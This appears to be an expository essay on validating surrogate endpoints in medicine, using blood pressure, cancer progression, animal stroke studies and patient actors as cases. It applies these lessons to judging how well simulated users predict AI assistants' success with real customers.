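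Published accounts differ on when IQWiG rejects a surrogate. The agency's lower cut-off is a correlation of 0.7, or an R² of 0.49. Weir and Taylor quote it as rejecting a surrogate if the lower end of the interval is below this value. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes it as rejecting a surrogate only if the upper end is below it. The difference affects one result in *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026), an analysis of 11 trials in metastatic prostate cancer. One statistical model gave an R² of 0.78 (0.53 to 0.90) and another gave 0.65 (0.40 to 0.90). If the upper end decides, both results are in the middle grade, which is how the analysts classed them. If the lower end decides, the surrogate would be rejected on the second model's result, because 0.40 is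 below 0.49.

Any fixed cut-off will also misclassify surrogates by chance. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) applied a validation rule to simulated collections of trials in which the true association was known. A surrogate passed as fully validated in only 75 percent of simulations when its true trial-level association was 0.95, in 28 percent when it was 0.65, and in about 5 percent when it was 0.3.

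Experts have not agreed on numerical thresholds for surrogates. *The search for valid surrogate endpoints*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, reports that a panel was still divided after two rounds of surveys. Participants at a later meeting agreed that trial-level analysis was necessary but listed correlation thresholds only for possible consideration. According to technical guidance published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), cut-offs may not be needed, and the guidance recommends looking at the predictions and their uncertainty.

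*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) reports an objection by the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues to judging surrogates by R². An R² of 1 doesn't occur in practice, and nobody can say which lower value is enough. Unless R² is 1, some uncertainty about the target outcome remains even if a new trial measures the surrogate perfectly. A trial that measures the target directly can keep reducing its uncertainty by enrolling more patients, as far as its budget allows.

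### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse answered this objection in 2006 with a measure in the surrogate's units, called the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the target outcome with reasonable confidence. To find it, statisticians draw a prediction band around the fitted line, usually wide enough to contain a new trial's result 95 percent of the time.

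For the six blood-pressure trials, the band extends about 3 strokes per thousand above and below the line in the middle of the data. It widens towards the ends, but suppose for simplicity that it is ±3 throughout. Its lower edge is then

$$-1 + 0.8 \times S\text{ effect} - 3 = 0.8 \times S\text{ effect} - 4$$

which is above zero only if the effect on the surrogate is greater than 5. A new drug that lowers systolic pressure by 3 mmHg more than placebo should prevent 1.4 strokes per thousand on average, but the band runs from 1.6 extra strokes to 4.4 prevented. At 5 mmHg it runs from 0 to 6 prevented, and at 8 mmHg from 2.4 to 8.4. Only above 5 mmHg does the whole band lie on the side of benefit.

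If a health service requires at least 2 strokes prevented per thousand, rather than just some benefit, the threshold rises to 7.5 mmHg. The new trial's result is also uncertain. If the trial estimates a fall of 6 mmHg with a confidence interval from 4 to 8, the true fall may be below the threshold. To allow for this, the prostate cancer analysis predicts a survival benefit only if the upper confidence limit of the hazard ratio (the rate of progression or death relative to the control group) is below 0.83.

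### Noise in the trial estimates

Each point in the regression is an estimate, and its error can make a surrogate look better or worse than it is. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2025) shows how this error can create an association where there is none. In the screening trials it covers, the surrogate is the reduction in late-stage cancers and the target is the reduction in deaths from cancer.

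Suppose that screening has no effect. In one trial, by chance, fewer people in the screened group develop late-stage cancer. Because late-stage cancers are more lethal, that group will probably also have fewer deaths. In another trial, by chance, the screened group has more of both. A graph of the trials' estimated effects on late-stage cancer and on deaths shows a rising line, because the same patients produce the errors in both estimates.

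Long and colleagues simulated ten trials of this kind, each with 20,000 people per group, and repeated this 100 times. The usual test found a significant slope in 94 percent of the repetitions, although screening had no effect on either outcome in any trial. When they made screening reduce late-stage cancer by 13 percent in every trial without preventing any deaths, the test found a significant slope 86 percent of the time. In a third simulation, the true effects on the two outcomes varied from trial to trial but were not linearly related, and the test still found a significant slope 17 percent of the time. With 100,000 people per group, this last error rate was only slightly higher than it should have been.

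The fitted slope is roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha, \beta) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_S, e_T)}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha) + \operatorname{Var}(e_S)}$$

where α and β are now the true effects and *e*<sub>S</sub> and *e*<sub>T</sub> are the errors in estimating them. If every trial has the same true effects, the terms with α and β are zero and the slope consists entirely of error. Long and colleagues prove that the errors correlate positively whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early ones in both groups. In patient-level data from a large lung-screening trial they estimated this correlation at 0.66. A big collection of trials with identical true effects and errors like these would show an R² of about 0.66², or 0.44. Giving larger trials more weight is no cure, since the simulated trials were all the same size.

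A meta-analysis of four ovarian cancer screening trials found a correlation of 0.99 between screening's effect on late-stage incidence and its effect on deaths, and suggested that late-stage incidence might be a suitable surrogate there. Long and colleagues later drew a 90 percent confidence region around each trial's result. For two of the trials, the region included the possibility that screening had no effect on either outcome, and for a third, that it had no effect on deaths. The fourth trial had only 27 deaths from ovarian cancer. They conclude that these trials provide little information about the surrogate. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, a larger review of 57 trials covering various cancers, found a correlation of 0.69, after two smaller reviews had reached inconsistent conclusions.

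Errors that are unrelated to each other have the opposite effect. They increase the denominator of the slope without changing the numerator, so the line becomes too flat. They also lower R². Suppose that a surrogate is perfect, but real differences between trials make up only 80 percent of the variation in each set of estimates. The expected R² is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.7.

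Statistical models can correct for both kinds of distortion if they include the size of each trial's errors and the correlation between them. Researchers can usually calculate the size from published results, but seldom the correlation. The best way to estimate the correlation is from individual patients' records, which sponsors often don't share.

### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure comes closest to being a gold-standard surrogate, but formal tests of it came late. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, examined 197 trials and found 18 that met their criteria, with almost 100,000 participants. These trials compared a blood-pressure drug with placebo or no treatment for at least six months and reported strokes. The surrogate threshold effect was 7.1 mmHg for systolic pressure and 2.4 mmHg for diastolic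 pressure. The calculation assumes that 90 percent of the variation in the measured pressure differences was real.

The trial-level R² was only 0.41 for systolic and 0.64 for diastolic pressure, so blood pressure, the best-established surrogate in medicine, falls below the conventional minimum of 0.7 on both measures. It is still useful, because we can expect a drug that lowers systolic pressure by 10 mmHg more than placebo to prevent strokes. A drug that lowers it by 4 mmHg more may well prevent some too, but we can't predict that confidently from these trials. The result applies only to stroke. Lassere and colleagues could not estimate a threshold for death from any cause using the same trials.

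HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's RNA in the blood, is another widely accepted surrogate. The biological case for it is strong because a drug that suppresses the virus acts on the cause of the disease. Bujkiewicz and colleagues use the fall of viral RNA below a set level, in several infections, as their example of a biologically plausible surrogate. The trial-level numbers are less familiar. Among laboratory measures, Lassere and colleagues found only two published threshold effects, neither of them for viral load. One was for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for death from cardiovascular disease. The other was for the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death.

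Bone mineral density is a more recent success. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified it as a surrogate for trials of osteoporosis drugs. The project began in 2013 and took about 12 years, even though trials had routinely measured bone density for decades and nobody had to collect new data.

### Progression-free survival in different cancers

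Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or spreads or the patient dies. It is a common surrogate for overall survival in advanced cancer, but its validity depends heavily on the disease and the available treatments.

| Cancer | Surrogate for overall survival | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced colorectal, earlier analysis | Progression-free survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
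| Advanced colorectal, later analysis | Progression-free survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Advanced breast | Time to second progression | 15 | 0.51 (0.04 to 0.80) |
| Advanced breast, longer follow-up | Time to second progression | 9 | 0.31 (includes 0) |
| Metastatic prostate, first treatment | Progression-free survival on scans | 11 | 0.78 (0.53 to 0.90) |

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports both colorectal results and attributes the drop to changes in the treatments available after the cancer progresses. In the earlier trials, the only treatments left at that point were based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy drug, so patients whose first treatment delayed progression tended to live longer by a similar amount of time. Once doctors had better drugs to offer after progression, survival depended more on those drugs and less on the treatment under test. The earlier trials also had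 only 1,744 patients in total, compared with 16,762 in the later analysis. The Institute for Progress still calls progression-free survival highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer, which fits the earlier result but not the later one.

Some association is expected in any case, because the surrogate partly contains the outcome it is meant to predict. A death without earlier progression counts as an event in both measures.

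Filis and colleagues note that earlier research did not support progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in advanced breast cancer. The FDA had approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival but, according to the Institute for Progress, withdrew the approval after further studies found no effect on overall survival. Filis and colleagues tested a surrogate that might be better, the time until the patient dies or the cancer progresses for a second time, on the next treatment. This measure includes some of what happens after the first progression, but it accounted for only half of the variation in effects on overall survival, and for less than a third when they used survival data from longer follow-up.

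Their subgroups show why R² should always be reported with the slope. In five trials in which fewer than 55 percent of patients had reached the second progression or died, R² was 0.42, which looks moderately encouraging. But the line sloped downwards, so treatments that did more for the surrogate tended to do less for survival. With only five trials, this may well be chance, and the confidence interval for the correlation covered the whole range from −1 to 1.

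A surrogate's validity can also differ between drugs for the same cancer. *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* (2018) examined tumour response as a surrogate for progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. It found a relatively strong relationship for one comparison, involving chemotherapy combined with drugs that block the growth-signal receptor EGFR. Bujkiewicz and colleagues add that a relationship may hold in trials against placebo but fail in trials against another active drug. They also describe an economic assessment that predicted the benefit of nivolumab, a modern immunotherapy, from a relationship estimated in trials of interferon, a much older drug that works differently.

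### Current practice

In a 2026 report for ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research, Bujkiewicz and colleagues advise the agencies that decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. They rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels, with trial-level association at the top, then individual-level association, then biological plausibility, which is necessary but never sufficient. They warn that economic models predicting longer survival from individual-level association alone are especially prone to the surrogate paradox.

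The report rejects plain regression of one set of effects on the other because that method treats every estimate as exact. Weighting trials by the precision of the target estimate is acceptable only for rough exploration, since it ignores the error in the surrogate estimate and the correlation between the two errors. The task force recommends models that account for both errors and their correlation, with data on individual patients where possible.

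It also recommends checking predictions on trials that weren't used to fit the line. With the six blood-pressure trials, we can leave out trial F and fit a line to the other five. The new line predicts that a fall of 10 mmHg will prevent 8.1 strokes per thousand, with a band from 4.4 to 11.8. The actual result, 6.0, lies inside the band.

When a drug class has too few trials, analysts can use models that borrow information from other classes while allowing the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome to differ between classes. These models need a fairly large number of trials from at least three classes or diseases. Agencies including NICE advise against assuming that a relationship found for one treatment or population holds for another.

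*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, published in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in March 2026, presents a scheme for grading individual surrogates. Each validation study gets a letter for the quality of its data source and points for other features, such as the number of trials and how uniformly they defined the endpoints. A study can earn up to eight points for trial-level association but only two for individual-level association. Two reviewers applied the scheme to 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer.

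| Surrogate in colorectal cancer | Range of grades | Median trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival (stage II and III colon cancer) | A18 or higher | 0.92 |
| Progression-free survival (metastatic) | B6 to A15 | 0.55 |
| Tumour response rate (metastatic) | B6 to A13 | 0.33 |

Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence behind it. The reviewers call for a reassessment of the others, particularly for immunotherapy.

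### What the test requires of a proxy

The test requires many comparisons. A line through two trials always fits perfectly, so R² is 1 whatever the data. If there had been four blood-pressure trials instead of six, with the same line and scatter, the band would be about ±4.8 and the threshold would rise from 5 to 7.3 mmHg. With twenty trials, the band would be about ±2.2 and the threshold about 4 mmHg. Enrolling more patients in each trial makes the points more precise but doesn't add more points. The effects on the surrogate must also vary, because trials that all lower blood pressure by 6 mmHg can't show what a fall of 2 or 10 would do.

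Each trial must measure the treatment's effects on both the surrogate and patients, and many surrogates in use lack trial evidence linking the two. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that linked treatment effects on the marker to effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

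For a simulated score, each data point would be a comparison between two assistants, with results from both simulated users and real people. The people would have to resemble the new assistant's future users, and the two assistants would have to differ in the same kind of way as the new assistant and the old one. Comparisons between larger and smaller models would be weak evidence about a change that makes an assistant more agreeable.

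## Stand-ins for patients and stand-ins for users

Blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size are measured in the patient whose outcome matters. The man whose cholesterol falls is the same man who may or may not have a heart attack years later. A simulated user, however, is separate from the real people an assistant serves. The simulated user Yusuf Rossi exists only during a test conversation, and nothing that happens to him there affects a real customer who wants a thermostat.

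If high cholesterol causes heart attacks, lowering this surrogate by any harmless means will prevent some of them. A developer can also raise a simulated score directly, by instructing the simulated customer to name every item in his first message. More test conversations then succeed, but real customers get the same results as before because the assistant hasn't changed.

A good biomarker *S* lies on the causal path from the treatment *Z* to the patient's outcome *T*. With simulated users, the assistant *Z* produces the score *S* in one set of conversations and the outcome *T* in another, so *S* does not cause *T*. The score may still predict the outcome because the same assistant takes part in both sets. An assistant that misreads the returns policy with simulated users will probably misread it with real ones too.

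Some of the medical criteria need adjusting for simulated users, though. Prentice's independence condition compares patients who have the same surrogate value, so it requires *S* and *T* from the same patient. A tester can match a simulated conversation with a human one only by task, and a correlation across tasks may simply reflect that some tasks are harder for both simulated and real users. The biological argument for a surrogate has no counterpart here. The trial-level approach still applies because it requires only that effects on *S* correlate with effects on *T*, whatever the reason.

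Developers argue from resemblance rather than from a biological mechanism. If simulated users react to an assistant as people do, its strengths and faults should show up with both. Medical researchers use the same argument when they test drugs on animals, as do examiners when they test doctors with actors playing patients.

### A stroke drug that protected animals

In an ischaemic stroke, a blockage cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, and the tissue there dies. The drug NXY-059 traps free radicals, highly reactive molecules that cause some of the damage. To test it, researchers blocked an artery in an animal's brain and compared the damage with and without the drug.

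*Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke* (Bath, Gray and colleagues) collected 15 such studies from 12 laboratories, covering 544 rats, 32 marmosets and nine mice. The drug shrank the damaged area and reduced the animals' movement problems. It worked for temporary and permanent blockages, and when given up to three hours after the artery closed. *Evidence for the efficacy of NXY-059 in experimental focal cerebral ischaemia* (MacLeod, Van Der Worp and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the drug reduced the volume of dead tissue by 43 percent on average. According to the review *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, it also met all the STAIR criteria, a checklist for animal evidence on stroke treatments.

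The first large trial in patients, SAINT I, seemed to confirm all this. In *NXY-059 for acute ischemic stroke*, Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 1,722 patients to the drug or a placebo within six hours of their stroke. After 90 days, patients on the drug had 20 percent higher odds of a better score on a disability scale (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 42 percent). But the drug did not improve their scores on a separate scale of neurological function.

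SAINT II enrolled 3,306 patients to check the finding and found no benefit on any measure. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) gives an odds ratio of 0.94 for limiting disability (interval 0.83 to 1.06). For the patients of both trials combined, the ratio was 1.02 (0.92 to 1.13).

The animal studies probably overstated the drug's benefit. MacLeod and colleagues found that only two of nine publications reported that the researchers had assigned animals at random, concealed the assignment and measured the damage without knowing which animals had received the drug. Studies that did not report these precautions found much larger benefits. Experimenters can make the same mistakes with simulated users, for example by adjusting the simulator's prompt after seeing which assistant is ahead.

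Even with better experiments, rats would have differed from stroke patients. Bath and colleagues conclude that a drug's efficacy in young, healthy, male animals is a poor guide to its efficacy in the clinic. Stroke patients are typically old, many have other illnesses, and they reach hospital late. The trials accepted patients up to six hours after the stroke, twice the longest delay at which the drug had worked in animals. The marmosets were more like people than the rats were, but the drug protected them too.

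A more recent review, *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, cautions that SAINT II showed only that this drug, at this dose and delay, failed in these patients, and not that free radicals are harmless in a stroke. The review adds that citicoline and albumin, which each have several plausible ways of protecting the brain, also failed in large trials. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that many drugs protected animals but none did better than a placebo in patients. Drugs that fail in animals seldom reach patients, so nobody knows how many useful ones the animal tests have screened out.

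### Doctors examined with patient actors

Patient actors resemble simulated users more closely. The doctor is in the assistant's position, and the actor works from a script with symptoms and a history. Examiners assume that a doctor who does well with actors will do well with patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) compared doctors' scores in such an examination with their later records.

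Canada introduced the examination in 1993 as a condition for a medical licence. It has 20 cases. In each, the doctor spends five or ten minutes with an actor while a trained physician marks a checklist of the questions and physical examinations that the case requires. In three or four cases the examiners also score communication, for instance with a patient who refuses treatment for a terminal illness. Doctors then answer written questions about diagnosis and management, which yield a problem-solving score.

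Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. Patients filed 1,116 complaints against them, and regulators upheld 696 of them. The table shows how the rate of upheld complaints changed when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower. A value of 1 means no change.

| Score | All upheld complaints (95% interval) | Complaints about quality of care (95% interval) |
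|---|---|---|
| Communication, with actors | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.62) | 1.38 (1.03 to 1.86) |
| Gathering information, with actors | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) |
| Problem solving, after seeing actors | 1.02 (0.88 to 1.19) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) |
| Clinical decisions, separate written test | 1.51 (1.25 to 1.84) | 1.77 (1.25 to 2.56) |

Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.5 for those in the top quarter. So the communication score, which came from a few short encounters with actors, predicted how doctors did with real patients years later. The other two scores from the same day had no relation to complaints. Noise can't explain this difference, because the communication score was the least reliable of the three.

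Patients may notice rudeness more easily than a question the doctor forgot to ask. But they evidently notice some clinical failures, because the written test predicted complaints about quality of care. The test's designers had selected the decisions where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients, and Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked. They suggest choosing the actors' cases and checklist items the same way. An encounter with an actor is much more like a consultation than a written test is, yet the written test predicted complaints at least as well as the best actor-based score.

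### Actors whom doctors take for patients

Doctors in an examination know they are being tested. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, measured how far practitioners' answers in a test differed from what they did at work. They interviewed 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80 percent of whom had no medical degree. One interviewer described a two-year-old with diarrhoea and read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions, while another wrote the questions down. A second interview covered a child with pneumonia. The practitioners had also agreed to unannounced visits by actors. Each received one visit from an actor posing as the father of a sick child he had left at home. The child was said to have diarrhoea in 178 visits and pneumonia in the other 162.

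In the interviews, 72.4 percent of practitioners said they would give the child with diarrhoea oral rehydration salts, the correct treatment. Only 17.4 percent of those visited by an actor offered the salts. In the interviews, 20.9 percent said they would offer potentially harmful drugs and no salts, but 71.9 percent did so with the actors. Practitioners also asked the actors fewer questions and spent an average of 1.6 minutes with them.

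For pneumonia, the gap almost disappeared. In the interviews, 11.8 percent of practitioners prescribed drugs but no antibiotics, compared with 14.8 percent with the actors. The interviews also did not reliably identify the better practitioners. Those who knew more about diarrhoea asked the actor more of the essential questions, but those who knew more about pneumonia did not.

Later studies of tuberculosis found gaps of a similar size. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81 percent of cases correctly in interviews, 45 percentage points more than with actors. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that in Delhi, chest X-rays or sputum tests were used 62 percentage points more often in interviews than with actors who presented the same symptoms. Because the gaps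 range from almost nothing to 62 points, no fixed correction could turn interview scores into predictions of practice.

Actors who pose as patients unannounced reveal what practitioners do in practice, because the practitioners believe the actors are patients. A simulated user can reveal what an assistant does in practice only if the assistant handles the conversation as it would a real one. The simulated user must also phrase its request as a customer would, which researchers can check by having people take the simulator's place.

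### People in the simulator's place

In the largest such comparison, Zhou and colleagues had people and language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific. Each participant read the task instruction, chatted with the assistant and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then gave the same role to 31 simulators: 18 proprietary models, nine open ones and four trained to imitate users or to write more like people.

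The participants were still only acting. GPT-5 screened their conversations, partly for whether they had made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, the screening rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. It may therefore have removed some realistic carelessness, in which case real customers would be harder to serve than these participants.

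The study compares people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour:

- *Communication style* covers things like message length, politeness and punctuation.
- *Information pattern* is how much customers disclose, and how early.
- *Clarification* includes questions to the assistant and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of strategy.

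Each dimension combines several measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a measure with the value *M* among simulated users and *H* among people, the similarity score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

The score is 100 if the two values are equal and 0 if only one of them is zero. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The difference was larger for messages of three words or fewer, which made up 29.0 percent of people's messages and 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and changed its strategy more than twice as often.

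One of the tasks was to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for identification, the participant typed only a name and a zip code. The lookup failed, so he tried a customer number. The assistant then asked which order he meant, and he wasn't sure. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it gave the details in full sentences and mentioned straight away that the customer did not remember the order number. The assistant found the order immediately. The simulated customer needed three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

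In an airline task, the assistant brought up the wrong booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another request. Such examples illustrate reactions to errors better than the error-reaction score does, because the score counts certain words in all of the customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake.

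The assistant completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call these simulators an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, stay polite and help the assistant past its errors. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure how much each behavior contributes to the higher success rate.

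The assistant did worse with the four specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. A simulated customer that loses track of its task will fail for reasons that have little to do with the assistant, so the worse results should not be taken as a sign that these simulators are realistic.

### The User-Sim Index

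To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index. The four dimensions *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D*<sub>4</sub> each count for a sixth:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{MAE})\Big]$$

ECE, the calibration error, is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average difference between the simulator's and a person's survey ratings of a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues also compared the three groups of participants with each other, which gave people an index of 92.7. People differ among themselves, so even a perfect simulator should score only about 93. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

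| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
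| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

More capable models are not necessarily better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and this pattern is no reason to assume that they imitate customers better.

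The comparison between GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matters more for the argument from resemblance. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people on all four dimensions, but its calibration error was twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, yet it had the lowest calibration error, as low as the error between two groups of people. It would therefore have been the better choice of the two for a developer who wanted to forecast success with people on these tasks.

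The index can fail to track outcomes in this way because it gives similar weight to behaviours whether or not they affect the errand. Dash use, for example, is one of the eight measures of communication style. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59 percent of its messages and people in 1.7 percent of theirs, which gives a similarity score of about 6. If a program removed the surplus dashes, the style score would rise by about 12 points and the index by about 2, almost certainly without changing the outcome of any conversation.

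### Prompting for more human behaviour

Zhou and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a better prompt. Based on what they had learned about people's behaviour, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They then compared this prompt with the standard one on those 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
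|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator more human in its politeness and in when it gave information. It also made the simulator express uncertainty twice as often as people do and, despite the instruction to show frustration, halved its expressions of emotion. The calibration error rose by more than half. This small experiment with one simulator doesn't rule out prompting as a fix, but it shows that a developer can correct two of a simulator's most obvious faults and end up with a worse forecast.

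τ-bench has always given its simulated customers some personality. Rossi's instruction, for example, calls him detail-oriented. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, found that models overact such hints, sometimes adding stage directions such as sniffling, and that the same hint produces very different behaviour in different models. When they removed the hints, the average success rate over six simulators rose from 61.4 to 68.4 percent on retail tasks but hardly changed on airline tasks.

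### Simulators based on real conversations

Chat logs let researchers compare simulated users with people who were pursuing their own goals. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected about 1,000 logged conversations in which someone used a chatbot for a single task, such as a job application, a health question or a song. They summarised each task in a sentence and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

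People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and GPT-5.2, when told to act as "a human user", wrote between 309 and 659. When Liu and colleagues gave these models a persona suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, each wrote even more, and GPT-5.2 reached 2,102 words. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves than people did, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude, much as Zhou and colleagues do, that simulated users cause too little friction and that tests with them may be too optimistic.

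The people in the logs had talked to various chatbots, while the simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini, so some of the differences between them may come from the assistant. The logs also don't record whether people got what they wanted. Comparing simulated users with the logs can therefore show that they behave differently from real people, but not how much this changes an assistant's success.

UserLM, the seventh simulator, is a model trained on logged conversations to write the user's side. It wrote 90 words per conversation, fewer than people did, and its vocabulary was much less varied than theirs. Its rate of language errors was close to people's. The comparison gave UserLM an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from the collection used to train it.

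UserLM's training seems to have helped much less on τ-bench, where it had to follow an instruction. Zhou and colleagues report that it included almost twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message as people did, and rarely expressed doubt. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. UserLM has only eight billion parameters, and its small size may explain its failure better than its training on real conversations does. The other three specially trained simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models.

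Zhu and colleagues use real conversations without training a new model. They had GPT-4o read the logs of more than 7,000 people and write a profile of each person's habits as a list of commands with examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and its examples are messages in which the person did so. They then had a simulator repeat 600 logged conversations, with and without the profiles, after removing any examples that came from the conversation under test. A judge compared each simulated conversation with the original on five aspects of the user's behaviour.

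With profiles, the share of matches rose from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Both figures include the user's technical knowledge, which matched about 93 percent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, which concern how people communicate, the average rose from 6.9 to 33.3 percent, a large improvement that still left about two-thirds of cases unmatched. The judge was GPT-4o, which had also written the profiles and played both the user and the assistant. It may be more sensitive to the features it had put into the profiles than to others that people would notice.

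The researchers then randomly assigned these profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant. The average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as the effect of a more realistic test. If ordinary simulators make the tasks too easy, a fall is at least in the right direction. But the changes varied widely. With gpt-oss-20b as the customer, success rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on retail tasks. No people played these customers for comparison, so we can't tell which changes brought the results closer to those with real users. Someone who types "hmm" while asking a chatbot about an essay may also write quite differently to an airline about a cancelled flight.

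### What resemblance can establish

Comparing how simulated and real customers behave is most useful for finding faults in the simulation. For example, if real customers often mention a second item late and simulated ones never do, a developer can distrust the score before any customer has used the assistant, and can guess that it is too high.

A close match is much weaker evidence, even on a behaviour that clearly matters. Suppose half of a shop's tasks involve one item and half involve two, and the assistant fails only when a customer with two items holds something back at first. In 100 real conversations, customers hold something back 40 times, always on two-item tasks, so the assistant fails 40 times. A simulator also holds something back in 40 of 100 conversations, but 20 of these are one-item tasks, where holding back does no harm. The simulator's similarity score on this behaviour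 is a perfect 100, but the assistant succeeds in 80 percent of the simulated conversations and only 60 percent of the real ones.

How well a simulator matches people may also depend on the assistant, because people react to what the assistant does. Zhou and colleagues observed people only with GPT-5.2. When they ran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, the simulators' ranking on the index stayed almost the same, but the comparison was still with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. A simulator might imitate customers well with a careful assistant but badly with one that accepts false premises, because simulated customers don't make real returns and so can't discover the assistant's mistake as people do, when the shop refuses to take an item back.

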